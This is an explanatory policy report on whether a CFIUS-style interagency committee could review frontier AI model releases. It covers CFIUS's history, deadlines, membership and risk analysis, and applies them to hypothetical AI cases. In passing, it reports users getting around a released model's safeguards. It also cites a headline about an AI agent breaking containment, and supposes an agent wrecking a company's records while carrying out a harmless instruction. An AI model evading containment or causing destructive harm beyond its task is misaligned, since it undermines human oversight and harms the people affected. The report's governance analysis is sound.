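# CFIUS as a Model for Overseeing Frontier AI

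## What CFIUS is and why it is proposed as a model for AI

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) is a group of federal agencies that examines foreign investments in American businesses, and some foreign purchases of land, for risks to national security. The Secretary of the Treasury chairs it, and its members include the departments of State, Defense, Justice, Commerce, Energy and Homeland Security, along with two offices from the Executive Office of the President. The committee can clear a deal, with or without conditions, or send it to the President, who alone can prohibit it. It considers only national security; other bodies handle harm to competition or consumers.

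Some lawmakers and policy groups have suggested CFIUS as a template for overseeing the most capable AI systems, which could mean either of two plans. In the first, the existing committee would review AI deals, such as a foreign fund's purchase of shares in an AI developer. In the second, the government would set up a similar committee to review new AI systems before release. A developer would notify the committee that it planned to release a system, and the agencies would examine the system and then allow the release, attach conditions or block it. Senators Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King described something like the second plan in their *Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024), which the policy archive AGORA reproduces. ControlAI's *2025 AI Action Plan Comments* (2025) mention a "CFIUS-like coordinating body" as one possible home for the government's AI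 safety institute. The second plan is harder to judge because CFIUS's legal powers all depend on there being a foreign buyer, and the release of an AI system may not involve one.

### How the committee got its powers

President Gerald Ford created CFIUS by executive order on May 7, 1975. The order, the White House's *Foreign Investment in the United States* (1975), directed representatives of six senior officials to follow trends in foreign investment, review individual investments that might affect the national interest, and send recommendations to higher levels of government. It gave them no power to block investments.

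In 1988, Congress gave the President the power to suspend or prohibit foreign takeovers through the Exon-Florio amendment, which added Section 721 to the Defense Production Act. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS)* (2025), the main worry in Congress was Japanese firms buying American companies with defense business. That December, President Ronald Reagan assigned the casework to CFIUS, under a procedure much like today's. The amended text in the National Archives' *Executive Order 11858* (1975) gave the committee 30 days to decide whether to investigate and 45 more to finish. If the members disagreed, the chairman had to present the differing views to the President.

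Congress rewrote Section 721 in 2007, after the Dubai Ports World affair, and established the committee in statute for the first time. The third big change, the Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act (FIRRMA), took effect on August 13, 2018, according to the Treasury's *CFIUS Laws and Guidance*. FIRRMA extended the committee's reach beyond takeovers to certain minority stakes and land purchases. It also lengthened the first stage of a case from 30 to 45 days, created a short form of filing, made some filings mandatory, and required the committee to look for deals that nobody had filed.

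The powers of an AI committee modeled on CFIUS would depend on which version of CFIUS it copied. A committee like the one created in 1975 would gather information about new AI models and give advice. Banning a model would require something like the 1988 law, and mandatory filing came later still.

### One deal from filing to decision

Suppose that a European investment fund agrees to buy 9 percent of a California company that trains AI models, and that the contract gives the fund a seat on the board. Nine percent does not, in this case, amount to control, and before 2018 that would have put the deal out of the committee's reach. Under the U.S. Congress' *Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act of 2018* (2018), the deal is a "covered transaction", one the committee has authority to review, if it meets two tests:

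- The company develops or makes critical technologies (a statutory category, mostly items under export control), or runs critical infrastructure, or holds sensitive personal data on Americans.
- The stake brings a board or observer seat, or access to technical information that is not public, or a part in decisions about the technology, infrastructure or data.

CFIUS could review a foreign fund's purchase of 9 percent of an AI company if the fund got a board seat and some of the company's technology was on the export-control lists. If the fund bought the same stake without a board seat, technical access or a say in the company's decisions, the deal would fall outside the committee's jurisdiction, however dangerous the company's models were.

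**Filing.** Most parties file by choice, but filing can be mandatory for deals that involve controlled technology, and it probably is for this one. The parties may send a declaration, which Congress meant to run to about five pages, and the committee must respond within 30 days. It can clear the deal, ask for a full notice, open a review on its own initiative, or say that it has too little information to decide. If it asks for a notice, the lawyers submit a draft. If the parties agree that the deal is a covered transaction, the committee must comment on the draft or accept the notice within ten business days. The main review period starts when the committee accepts the final version.

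The Treasury and a second agency lead the review, which ends by day 45. The Director of National Intelligence analyzes the threat from the deal, and the agencies ask what the fund's director could see, such as training methods, customer lists, and perhaps the model itself. The committee may suspend the deal during the review.

**Investigation, up to day 90.** If the agencies still have concerns, they open an investigation of up to 45 days. They also investigate if a foreign government controls the buyer or if the target is critical infrastructure, unless officials find that the deal will do no harm. Much of the bargaining over conditions happens at this stage. For the AI company, plausible conditions would keep the fund's director out of technical discussions, limit access to the model's files to named staff and bring in an outside auditor. CFIUS's annual report for 2025 includes measures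 similar to each of these.

**Extension, up to day 105.** In "extraordinary circumstances", the head of the lead agency can ask for one 15-day extension. Such extensions used to be very rare. The law firm Kirkland & Ellis' *CFIUS at 50* (2026) counts one in 2023, two in 2024 and eight in 2025.

The committee can refer the deal to the President at any point in the review or investigation. The President then has 15 days to decide, which can take the process up to day 120, and must announce the decision publicly. To block the deal, the President must find credible evidence that the foreign investor might act in a way that threatens national security, and that no other law gives adequate protection.

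A CFIUS case can run past the 120-day limit. Parties who need more time to negotiate can ask to withdraw their notice and file it again, which restarts the clock. They withdrew 61 of the notices filed in 2025 and refiled 51 of those. The clock also stops when Congress fails to fund the government, and funding lapses froze active cases from 2025 for more than 120 days in total. An AI developer with a launch date would therefore have reason to treat the length of a 45-day review on this model as uncertain.

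The fund's case can end in several ways:

- The committee finds no unresolved concern and closes the case.
- The committee clears the deal under a mitigation agreement, a binding set of conditions that one or more agencies then monitor.
- The parties give up the deal, either for business reasons or because they and the committee cannot agree on conditions.
- The President prohibits the deal or, if it has already closed, orders the fund to sell its stake.
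- The President declines to act, and the deal goes ahead.

A declaration can also end without a real answer. In that event the parties may file a notice or take their chances.

Safe harbor is the main incentive to file with CFIUS voluntarily. Once the committee closes a case, or the President decides not to act, the government will not ordinarily reopen the deal. The protection is lost if the parties gave false or incomplete material information, or if they seriously breach a mitigation agreement. If nobody filed, the committee can review the deal years after it closed, and the parties may be forced to divest.

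In 2025 the committee handled 347 filings: 207 notices and 140 declarations.

| Stage | Time limit | Cases filed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Assessment of a declaration | 30 days | 140 |
| Review of a notice | 45 days | 207 |
| Investigation | 45 more days | 114 |
| Extension | 15 more days | 8 |
| President's decision | 15 days | 2 |

Fifteen of the notices ended in clearance under a mitigation agreement. Parties abandoned ten deals, seven over security and three for commercial reasons. Two cases ended in presidential orders against the deal. The 2,263 notices from 2016 to 2025 led to only nine presidential decisions.

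These are counts of filings, and refiling inflates them. Kirkland & Ellis estimate that the 207 notices represent about 170 separate deals. CFIUS reports that it cleared 67 percent of transactions in the first stage, but only about 180 of the 347 filings, or roughly 52 percent, can have ended that way. The committee's percentage is probably higher because it counts deals rather than filings. An easy case takes a month or six weeks, while the median case that closed in investigation took 91 days.

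### Frontier models and what it means to release one

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability yet reached. Which models qualify changes as the technology advances, so it is hard for lawmakers to specify in advance whom a rule covers. The senators' framework therefore covered models whose training takes more than 10^26 operations (single steps of arithmetic) and that are broadly capable or intended for bioengineering, chemical engineering, cybersecurity or nuclear work. A developer can estimate the number of operations before training starts, so it suits a notice requirement. But computing power is only a stand-in for capability, and better training methods can produce an equally capable model with less of it. The senators took the figure from an earlier executive order and expected regulators to revisit it regularly. Executive Order 14409,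 of June 2026, instead relies on the National Security Agency to designate models for their cyber capabilities.

A trained model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and the software that runs them. A developer can release it in two main ways. With hosted access, the weights stay on servers that the developer controls, and customers send requests through an app or a programming interface. The developer can refuse some requests, keep logs, close an account, or withdraw the model. With an open-weight release, the developer publishes the weights for download. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run the model, retrain it, or remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot recall the copies and may not know who has them. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that open-weight models from China are widely used across the American economy and that much of this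 use is hard to track.

There are options in between, such as limiting access to vetted customers. The senators proposed tiered licenses that would allow open release of low-risk models and narrow access as the risk rises.

This difference matters for the comparison because much of what CFIUS does depends on being able to act later. It monitors conditions for years, and it can reopen a case if the parties lied. If an investment turns out badly, the President can order the investor to sell. Hosted access has rough equivalents to these powers, since the developer can tighten a filter or switch the model off. Downloaded weights have no equivalent of divestment, so a reviewer would have to get the decision right the first time. Unlike a deal, a release also has no closing date. A developer can start with a few testers, widen access, connect the model to new tools and update it every few weeks,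 so a statute would have to specify which of these steps requires a filing.

### The argument for copying CFIUS

The proposals that name CFIUS tend to do so in a line or two. The argument below is a reconstruction, drawn from those proposals and from the features of CFIUS that would make it attractive. It has five premises:

1. The risks of a frontier model cut across several agencies' fields of expertise.
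2. Intelligence agencies know things relevant to those risks that developers and other agencies do not.
3. The government can induce or compel developers to give notice of a release in time to act on it.
4. Conditions will usually deal with the risk, so the government will seldom need a ban.
5. The public can trust officials to use wide discretion in confidence.

If all five hold, a standing committee of agencies, with intelligence support, should privately review each major release beforehand and normally allow it with conditions.

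The claim about expertise has the most support. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* lists cyber, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, along with progress toward self-improving AI and the loss of human control. No single department covers all of these. The Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* names nine US bodies that could contribute and finds that none is clearly responsible for model evaluation or release decisions. It also warns that the authority to act and the specialists needed to evaluate a frontier model are often in different bodies. A committee can bring these bodies together but cannot supply skills that none of them has, and it is not obvious which department would be responsible for loss of control.

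Every full CFIUS case already uses intelligence, but in those cases analysts investigate specific parties. They can ask who owns the fund and whom its managers answer to. A public release of an AI model has millions of possible users and no named counterparty. Analysts might still know which groups are seeking a particular capability or who is trying to steal the weights, so the premise could well be true, but for a different kind of intelligence work from the kind CFIUS relies on.

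Applying the CFIUS model to AI would require new law to give developers a reason to notify the government. Companies file with CFIUS to gain safe harbor, because the government can still force a sale if a deal goes unfiled. AI developers would have the same reason to come forward only if the government had comparable power over releases it had not reviewed. So far, much has depended on goodwill. In May 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government*, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluate new systems before release, but officials have no power to block them. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* objects that a developer can leave such an arrangement at any time, and argues for compulsory vetting. That would solve the notice problem, but mandatory filing is the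 exception at CFIUS, even among declarations, of which only 51 of 140 were mandatory in 2025.

Presidential orders are rare, but the 2025 figures show that conditions resolve security concerns less often than that rarity suggests. Most filings needed no conditions. Among the 24 notices where security concerns led to an agreement, an abandoned deal or a ban, 15 deals went ahead under conditions. Seven were abandoned because the committee could find no adequate terms or the parties would not accept them, and the President stopped two. That is a modest majority, in a field where agencies can monitor a company for years afterward. The record is at least a relevant precedent for hosted models, but it is little guide to open weights, since most conditions lose their force once the files are public.

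Of the five premises, confidence in private discretion has the least evidence behind it, partly because secrecy hides the cases that would test it. By law, CFIUS must keep filings confidential, usually including the fact that the parties have filed. This protects the trade secrets that companies hand over and the classified material that agencies rely on. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* argues instead that an AI developer should get written reasons and a route of appeal, because it cannot meaningfully challenge a decision that it does not understand. This premise is also the easiest of the five to give up, since a committee could pool expertise, use intelligence, compel notice and set conditions, and still publish its reasons with the secrets left out.

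## Who sits on the committee and how it decides

CFIUS has nine standing members. Seven are department heads named in Section 721, which is part of the U.S. Code's *War and National Defense*. The other two are the U.S. Trade Representative and the head of the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which advises the President on science. Their seats come from an executive order, the White House's *Further Amendment of Executive Order 11858* (2008), so a later President could remove either of them without asking Congress.

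| Member | Contribution to investment cases | Likely contribution to reviewing an AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Treasury (chair) | Finance, ownership structures, investment policy | Experience of running a confidential interagency review |
| State | Foreign relations, arms exports | Talks with allied governments about access |
| Defense | Military technology and supply chains | Classified cyber testing at the National Security Agency |
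| Justice | Law enforcement, lawsuits to enforce presidential orders | Knowledge of cybercrime, enforcement |
| Commerce | Export controls, data on foreign investment | Model evaluations at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation |
| Energy | Nuclear technology, the power grid | Supercomputers and weapons scientists at the national laboratories |
| Homeland Security | Critical infrastructure | Defense of civilian networks |
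| U.S. Trade Representative | Trade and investment agreements | Little |
| OSTP | Scientific advice | Scientific advice |

The Agriculture Department joins only for deals that involve farmland, agricultural biotechnology or the agriculture industry. Congress created this part-time seat in 2024, and the Congressional Research Service notes that some members of Congress want to make it a full one. The Secretary of Labor and the Director of National Intelligence belong to the committee but cannot vote, and the Director's only role is to supply analysis. Five White House officials may observe, take part where appropriate and report to the President: the budget director, the chairman of the Council of Economic Advisers, and the President's assistants for national security, economic policy and homeland security.

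Other departments, such as Health and Human Services, take part when a case needs them. That would probably be too little for AI, because biological weapons are among the main risks that developers and officials worry about, and Health and Human Services has much of the government's knowledge of dangerous pathogens. Congress could probably fix this easily by following the precedent of Agriculture's seat and giving Health and Human Services a vote on any model with advanced biological capabilities.

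### From case officers to the President

As chair, the Secretary of the Treasury calls meetings, receives filings, issues the regulations and speaks for the committee to Congress and the public. Nobody else can act for the committee without the chair's authority, although the chair must consult the other members first.

The chair names one or more lead agencies for each case. In practice, Treasury leads with a second agency that knows the subject. If a European fund wanted a stake in a California AI company, the co-lead might be Commerce, because the company's technology is under export controls, or Defense, if the company had military contracts. Any member can make its own inquiries into a deal, but it must talk to the companies through the lead agency or with the lead agency present. The lead agency must tell the chair about any important step it plans, early enough for the committee to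 stop it.

Members decide by consensus, and Section 721 contains no rule for a majority vote. A member that sees an unresolved risk must recommend suspending the deal, attaching conditions or sending it to the President, and must help write the supporting analysis. Members who prefer a different course must justify it in writing. If one member tells the chair at the end of the 45-day review that the deal still threatens national security, the committee must investigate, even if Treasury disagrees.

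Limits on delegation send hard cases to senior officials. Each member has a Senate-confirmed official, an assistant secretary or someone of similar rank, who handles CFIUS work. Only a deputy secretary or an under secretary can authorize the committee to open a review on its own initiative. Only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of the Treasury can grant a 15-day extension. A dispute that the case officers cannot settle therefore goes to political appointees, and eventually to the cabinet. If the members still cannot agree whether to recommend a ban, the executive order requires them to send the case to the President, as they did with Nippon Steel's bid for U.S. Steel.

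When the committee clears a deal, the chair and the head of the lead agency certify to Congress that no national security concern remains unresolved. They can delegate their signatures, but not below assistant secretary. The certificates go to the party leaders in both chambers, the banking and financial services committees, and the committees that oversee the lead agency. Because both must sign, Treasury cannot clear a deal without the lead agency also taking responsibility for it.

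The power to prohibit a deal stays with the President partly because cabinet secretaries are equals. If the Defense Secretary wants to stop a deal and the Treasury Secretary wants to allow it, only the President has authority over both. Another reason is accountability. Courts cannot review the President's decision to block a deal or the findings behind it, and such a power is easier to defend when an elected official has to use it in public.

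This arrangement suits a committee that sends the President about one case a year. An AI committee that copied it would need the President to decide every outright refusal, which could be awkward if refusals were common or had to be made within hours.

### Why Treasury chairs, and who would do so for AI

Executive Order 11858 commits the United States to support foreign investment "unequivocally", as long as that is consistent with national security. Treasury has the strongest interest of any member in supporting investment, because attracting capital is part of its job. Officials at Defense or Homeland Security will take the blame if a foreign owner steals military technology, but they lose little if a harmless investor goes elsewhere. Congress placed the assistant secretary who runs CFIUS work in Treasury's Office of International Affairs, among officials who deal with foreign finance ministries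 and investors.

Treasury's interest in open investment shows in how it runs the process. In CFIUS's report covering 2025, the assistant secretary promises companies a better "customer service experience" and describes a pilot program to speed up filings by investors from allied countries. *CFIUS and America First Investment* (Heifetz and Grotto, 2025) also treats an open climate for investment as one of the committee's purposes, alongside keeping sensitive technology from hostile buyers. Treasury can argue for a deal and set the agenda, but it cannot overrule a security department that insists on an investigation.

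An AI committee would similarly need to be chaired by a department that loses something when the government delays a useful model. A case could be made for Commerce, Energy or Treasury.

The Commerce Department already tests frontier models through its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and administers export controls through its Bureau of Industry and Security. Third Way considers it an advantage that both powers would be in the same department. Commerce also has a commercial mission. According to the House Science Committee (2026), the job of CAISI's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is to promote American innovation and industrial competitiveness.

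The main evidence against Commerce comes from June 2026. Days after Anthropic released its Fable 5 model to the public, the department ordered the company to keep all foreign nationals from using it, citing reports that users could get around the model's safeguards. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *License to model* (2026) reports that Commerce gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply, and that the company disabled access to the most powerful version. Because Commerce itself enforced this restriction, it would not reliably restrain the security agencies. Third Way also worries that the White House could pressure any agency with the power to approve releases, though this objection applies equally to Energy and Treasury.

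Energy's claim to the chair rests on its laboratories, which have supercomputers, security clearances and long experience with nuclear weapons. The department is also spending heavily on AI. In the Washington Examiner's *An AI agent just broke containment. Congress needs a $3 billion response*, the president of the University of Arizona, who chairs a departmental subcommittee on the Genesis Mission, cites a $1.2 billion request for the program for fiscal 2027. The program links AI supercomputers and research facilities to speed up scientific discovery. The money would pay for equipment and scientists that could be useful to a reviewer, but the program's purpose is research, and it gives Energy no particular stake in how soon a company can sell a chatbot. Energy would make a better co-lead on nuclear risks than a chair.

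Treasury has run CFIUS for decades and knows how to handle confidential filings. It also already has a role in AI policy. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), lists Treasury first among the departments that design the voluntary framework for pre-release review, and directs it to form a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities. However, the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that Treasury did not specifically request money for the clearinghouse in fiscal 2027. Treasury's reason for chairing CFIUS also applies poorly to model releases, which bring in no foreign capital.

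Commerce looks like the best of the three, since it has the testers and an interest in American companies getting their products to market. The Fable 5 order is a reason to limit what Commerce could do alone. Congress could borrow two rules from CFIUS. A second department would have to sign each clearance, and only the President could issue a lasting ban.

### How much expertise a committee can pool

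The argument for copying CFIUS assumed that a committee would pool knowledge that no single department has. CFIUS does seem to do this for investments. Seven agencies signed the mitigation agreements under which it cleared 15 notices from 2025, so Treasury does not do all the work. Much of the pooling happens inside the departments. DTSA's *Assessing & Managing Risk* describes how this works at the Defense Technology Security Administration, a Pentagon office that looks for military technology a foreign buyer could acquire through a deal. The office consults regional and functional offices to settle the policy staff's position, and works with the acquisition office, which leads for the department, on conditions for the deal.

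Even so, Treasury decided in 2025 that it needed scientists of its own. Its Office of Investment Security, which supports the committee, employs case officers who review deals and staff who look for unfiled transactions and monitor compliance. The new Office of Research and Analysis added scientists, engineers and data specialists. According to Kirkland & Ellis, it is one of six offices within Investment Security, and its staff examine what a technology can do, how easily it could be transferred and what a foreign owner would learn from it. If Treasury, as chair, relied wholly on other departments' experts, it would have trouble checking how a company or another department described a technology, though Treasury has not said that the other members' advice was inadequate.

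OSTP could not have filled the gap on its own. Its $8 million budget covers all its work, and CFIUS is a small part of that work.

An AI committee would depend on its technical staff even more than CFIUS does. Treasury's engineers usually study a product whose maker understands it well, and ask what would happen if a foreign company owned it. Evaluators of a frontier model have to find out what it can do, which even its developer may not fully know. They need secure computers, specialists in several kinds of weapon, and time to try many ways around the model's safeguards. A committee of nine departments would have none of these resources unless at least one department had already paid for them.

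CAISI is the obvious supplier, but it is small. In August 2026 Third Way put its budget at $15 million, citing the Institute for Progress, which estimates that CAISI would need at least $84 million a year to do the work assigned to it in the administration's AI Action Plan. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that Congress appropriated up to $10 million for fiscal 2026. The $15 million figure may be higher because an operating budget can include money from other accounts.

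Other estimates of what CAISI needs are of similar size. Third Way wants at least $100 million a year. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes a larger "CAISI+" with its own high-security computing facilities, which would cost $155 million to $275 million to set up and $67 million to $155 million a year to run. All three organizations are arguing for a bigger center, so their estimates may be high. But even half of the lowest estimate is more than double the present budget.

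CAISI has more political support than its budget suggests. Michael Kratsios, who sits on CFIUS as director of OSTP, told a House hearing in January that CAISI could benefit from more resources (FedScoop, 2026). In June the House Science Committee voted unanimously for a bill to establish the center in law. The bill would authorize $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, and the committee's chairman said he supported a higher figure. The America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* also recommends more funding and a statute to protect CAISI's mission from political turnover.

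The two offices' headcounts are harder to compare. CFIUS's summary of its hiring for 2025 gives no staff numbers for Investment Security, and Third Way calls CAISI understaffed without giving a figure. If five developers each released a major model every three months, CAISI would have 20 reviews a year, against 347 filings at CFIUS, so the number of cases is not the main difficulty. If CAISI spent its entire $15 million on those reviews, it would have $750,000 for each and nothing left for setting standards or studying foreign models.

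### Whether it could keep up

CFIUS tends to use all the time the law allows. For filings from 2025, declarations took an average of 30.1 days against a limit of 30, and notices that closed in the first stage took 45.4 days against a limit of 45. (The averages can exceed the limits because a deadline that falls on a weekend moves to the next working day.) The 45 days start only once officials accept the formal notice. Officials took an average of 5.35 business days to comment on a draft notice and 3.44 more to accept the formal one, which adds nearly two weeks, not counting the time lawyers spend on revisions. If Congress gave an AI committee 45 days, a routine review would probably take about two months.

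Those averages leave out three funding lapses, during which Section 721 suspended every deadline:

- October 1 to November 12, 2025, when all agencies lost funding.
- January 31 to February 3, 2026, when Treasury and several other members did.
- February 14 to April 30, 2026, when only parts of Homeland Security did.

The Homeland Security lapse accounts for 76 of the roughly 123 days. For most of the lost time, Treasury had funding, but the committee's deadlines were frozen because one of its nine members, Homeland Security, did not. The 45-day review of a notice accepted on January 5, 2026, could have run until the second week of May. Staff kept working on cases where they could, so some probably finished sooner, but the companies had no date to plan around.

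A bigger committee would be more exposed to this problem, since each added member has its own budget that can lapse. Congress could write a narrower rule for AI that paused the review deadline only when the lead agency or the evaluators lost their funding. It could also let a release go ahead once the deadline passed, even during a shutdown. That would give developers certainty, but a dangerous model could reach the public because Congress had failed to pass a budget.

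Even with the government fully funded, the timetable fits AI poorly. Third Way says frontier models ship on a timescale of months. Anthropic gave selected organizations access to its Mythos model in April 2026 and about two months later, in June, released Fable 5, which Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer describe as essentially Mythos with safeguards for public use. The median CFIUS case that closes in investigation takes 91 days, so a committee working at that pace would still have been examining Mythos when Fable 5 was ready. Delay also does more harm than in most acquisitions, because a model held back for three months may come out behind a competitor's newer one, whereas a company that waits that long to close a merger usually still gets the same business.

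An AI committee could save time by preparing before a formal review begins. The Director of National Intelligence can begin work on a deal before CFIUS accepts the notice, and evaluators could likewise start testing a model while it is still in training. Treasury's pilot program for known investors collects detailed information about an investor in advance, so officials don't have to start from nothing with each deal. An AI committee could keep a similar file on each developer's security and testing practices and concentrate on what was new in each model. With this preparation, 30 days might be enough for an ordinary upgrade. Executive Order 14409 allows the government up to 30 days with a model before the developer shares it with other trusted partners.

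A sudden danger requires a faster process, and the 90-minute order to Anthropic shows that the government can move quickly when one department holds the power. Third Way objects that the order followed another company's report of a way around the safeguards, not a systematic evaluation. As a middle course for urgent cases, CFIUS lets its chair suspend a pending deal on the committee's behalf, but only while the review or investigation lasts. The members must then clear the deal or refer it to the President. The same power over hosted models would let officials halt access within hours and then give the other departments a fixed period to decide whether the halt was justified.

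## Intelligence assessments and the analysis of risk

CFIUS relies on the Director of National Intelligence, who coordinates the country's intelligence agencies, for information about foreign investors. Under Section 721(b)(4), in the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense*, the Director must analyze any threat to national security from a covered transaction and include the views of every intelligence agency with something relevant to contribute. The analysis must also identify known intelligence gaps. If analysts report nothing against an investor, the committee needs to know whether the agencies looked and found nothing or could not look.

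The Director has 30 days from the date the committee accepts a notice to provide the analysis. The limit was 20 days until FIRRMA, part of U.S. Congress' *Review of Foreign Investment and Export Controls* (2018), extended it. FIRRMA also requires the committee to send the analysis to the House and Senate intelligence committees after a case ends. The Director can amend the analysis later, and if a deal goes ahead under a mitigation agreement, the lead agency can ask for an update.

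FIRRMA also introduced a shorter product called basic threat information. The Director may supply it instead of a full analysis if the deal is a purchase or lease of land, if analysts have fully assessed every foreign party within the past 12 months, or if the deal meets other criteria that the Director and the committee have agreed on. The Pentagon also receives basic threat information, rather than a full analysis, when parties file a declaration.

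The timetable is tight. DoD (2021), the Defense Department's internal instruction on CFIUS cases, gives the department's offices until day 21 of a review to submit their assessments of any security concerns. The Director's analysis may not arrive until day 30, and the department must decide by day 45 whether to ask for an investigation. Experts on the technology may therefore have written most of their analysis before they read anything about the investor. For a declaration, the intelligence and the department's final position are both due by day 30, so officials could receive the intelligence on the day their position is due.

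### Why the Director has no vote

The Director receives every notice but has no vote or policy role. The committee must also run its process so that the analysis stays independent and objective. The law firm Freshfields' *ODNI Releases 2025 Threat Assessment* (2025) explains that the intelligence agencies take no view on what the committee should decide.

This rule exists mainly because the committee's members want different things. If Treasury or Defense wrote the threat assessment, it could win the argument by describing the investor as harmless or hostile. Analysts who had recommended blocking a deal would also have a reason to play down later evidence that they were wrong.

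CFIUS has had trouble before with an office that held two roles. *Senate Report 109-264*, from 2006, cites a finding by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, that one Treasury office had conflicting duties to encourage foreign investment and to review it. Analysis and decision are a different pair of roles, but combining them carries a similar risk, because an office's other goals can affect how it reads the evidence.

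The Director is not fully insulated from politics, because the President appoints the Director and makes the final decision in the hardest cases. Freshfields compared the intelligence agencies' public threat surveys for 2024 and 2025 and found them largely consistent on the subjects that matter to CFIUS, despite a change of leadership. That is mildly reassuring, but the assessments of individual deals, which are secret, would be a better test.

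### Threat, vulnerability and consequence

The Director's analysis supplies one of the three parts of a CFIUS risk analysis. The committee must carry out a risk analysis before it suspends a deal, imposes conditions or refers a case to the President. The Treasury Department's *Provisions Pertaining to Certain Investments in the United States by Foreign Persons* (2020) defines the parts:

- Threat is a function of a foreign person's intent and capability to harm national security. A "foreign person" can be an individual, a company or a government.
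- Vulnerability is the extent to which the nature of the American business leaves national security open to harm.
- Consequence is the harm that could reasonably result if the threat actor exploited the vulnerabilities.

The analysis must include "credible evidence" of the risk. The regulation does not define that phrase or specify how likely the harm must be. It does not define national security either. When a commenter pointed this out, Treasury made no change and referred to the list of factors in Section 721. The standard probably rules out pure speculation but leaves members plenty of room to disagree.

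The Defense Department applies a stricter rule in its own analysis, counting only the new risk that would arise "because, and only because, of the transaction". If a foreign government can already buy a product on the open market, owning the company that makes it may add little risk.

In July 2026 CFIUS published a matrix of the eight kinds of risk it finds most often. The matrix describes the threat, vulnerability and consequence for each and gives some sample conditions. CFIUS wrote it for investments, so the AI equivalents in the right-hand column below are inferences.

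| Risk category | Possible harm from a foreign owner | Nearest equivalent in a model release |
|---|---|---|
| Critical infrastructure | Disruption of vital systems, such as the power grid | Attackers use the model against the same systems |
| Cybersecurity | New or exploited weaknesses in computer systems | Attackers use the model to find and exploit software flaws |
| Information security | Access to sensitive operational or technical data | The model reveals such data from its training |
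| Personal data security | Access to sensitive personal data | The model reveals personal data from its training |
| Product integrity | Worse products for critical security missions | Agencies rely on a model that is faulty or that someone has tampered with |
| Proximity concerns | Spying from a site near a government facility | None |
| Supply assurance | Loss of products that security agencies need | The developer withdraws a model that agencies use |
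| Technology transfer | Sensitive technology or know-how reaches an adversary | Adversaries download the weights or learn from the model's answers |

Some of the dangers on OpenAI's list do not fit the eight categories well. Help with biological weapons could loosely count as technology transfer if a foreign adversary received it. Loss of human control over an AI system does not fit any category.

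The matrix also describes threats a little more broadly than the regulation does. Each entry covers a foreign person who shows intent and capability to cause the harm, or who takes "actions that could result in" it. An investor who was careless with sensitive data but meant no harm might fall under that wording.

### A state-linked investor in an AI company

Suppose a fund partly owned by a foreign government wants to buy 12 percent of an American company that develops frontier models. The fund would get a board seat. The company keeps its model weights on its own servers and has never published them.

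Intelligence analysts would first assess the threat from the fund. To judge its intent, they would try to find out whether the government picks the fund's managers, whether the fund has passed technology to the state before, and whether the country's military wants the weights. To judge capability, they would ask whether the state has people who could copy the weights unnoticed and enough computing power to run the model. According to Freshfields, the assessment can also cover a relevant third party, and investors from other countries should expect scrutiny if they have significant business ties to China. The analysts might report that the state has a program to acquire foreign AI, but that they do not know what the fund has promised its government in private.

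Other officials would assess the company's vulnerability. The Defense Department uses its own specialists, research from many sources, information from the parties and advice from other agencies. In this case, the experts would ask how many employees can copy the weights, whether a board member could request a technical briefing, and whether the company would notice a very large file leaving its network. If 200 employees had access and the company kept poor logs, it would be highly vulnerable, even to an investor with a small stake.

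The consequence would be that a foreign state had a frontier model without paying to train one. The state's engineers could remove the safeguards and use the model to look for flaws in American software, and the developer would be unable to see what they asked it to do. In the matrix, this would fall under technology transfer. If the board member also learned how the company protected its systems, that would fall under information security.

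The regulation gives no formula for combining the three parts. On these facts, the committee would probably find a serious risk and either negotiate conditions or send the case to the President. Different facts could change the result. If the company had already published the weights, the fund would gain nothing by copying them. If the state's hackers could already reach the weights from outside, the board seat would add less risk than it seemed to. The company would then need better security regardless of who owned it.

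According to CFIUS's account of its risk framework, the committee must also find that other laws, apart from the President's emergency economic powers, do not adequately address the problem. If export controls already barred the company from giving the weights to the fund, officials would have to explain why those controls were not enough.

### A domestic release with no foreign buyer

Now suppose the company has no foreign investors and plans to release its newest model to the public. CFIUS's definition of threat requires a foreign person, and this case has no foreign buyer to assess. The definition of consequence depends on what "the threat actor" might exploit, so it does not apply either. An official who followed the definitions literally would find no risk, even if the model could teach anyone to make a nerve agent.

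Congress could fix this by defining the threat as anyone likely to misuse the model, American or foreign. It could also include threats that involve no adversary. Federal building managers use the same three-part analysis, and WBDG, a guide to building design, counts accidents and natural events as threats alongside deliberate attacks. Accidents have no intent to assess, so an analyst has to estimate how likely they are. The same approach could cover an AI agent that wrecked a company's records while carrying out a harmless instruction.

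If "threat" meant those likely to misuse the model, analysts would ask which criminals, terrorists and governments wanted to do something it could help with, and what else they would need. A gang trying to hold a hospital's records for ransom needs little more than computers, while a group trying to spread a disease also needs a laboratory and people who can work in it.

The vulnerability would lie mostly outside the company, for example in hospitals with out-of-date software, but it would also include any weakness in the model's safeguards. The consequence would be the harm from attacks that would have failed or never happened without the release. For a hosted model, officials could subtract the attacks that the developer would probably detect and stop, but they could not do this for a model with open weights.

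The Defense Department's rule about new risk would be especially important here. If criminals can already download a model that is nearly as good, a new release adds only the risk that comes from the difference between the two. But a committee that judged each release separately could approve ten small increases in risk without considering the total. Congress anticipated a similar problem with investments, and its 2018 law says that CFIUS may consider the cumulative effect of recent deals in a single technology. An AI committee would need the same permission.

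### What intelligence can add to model testing

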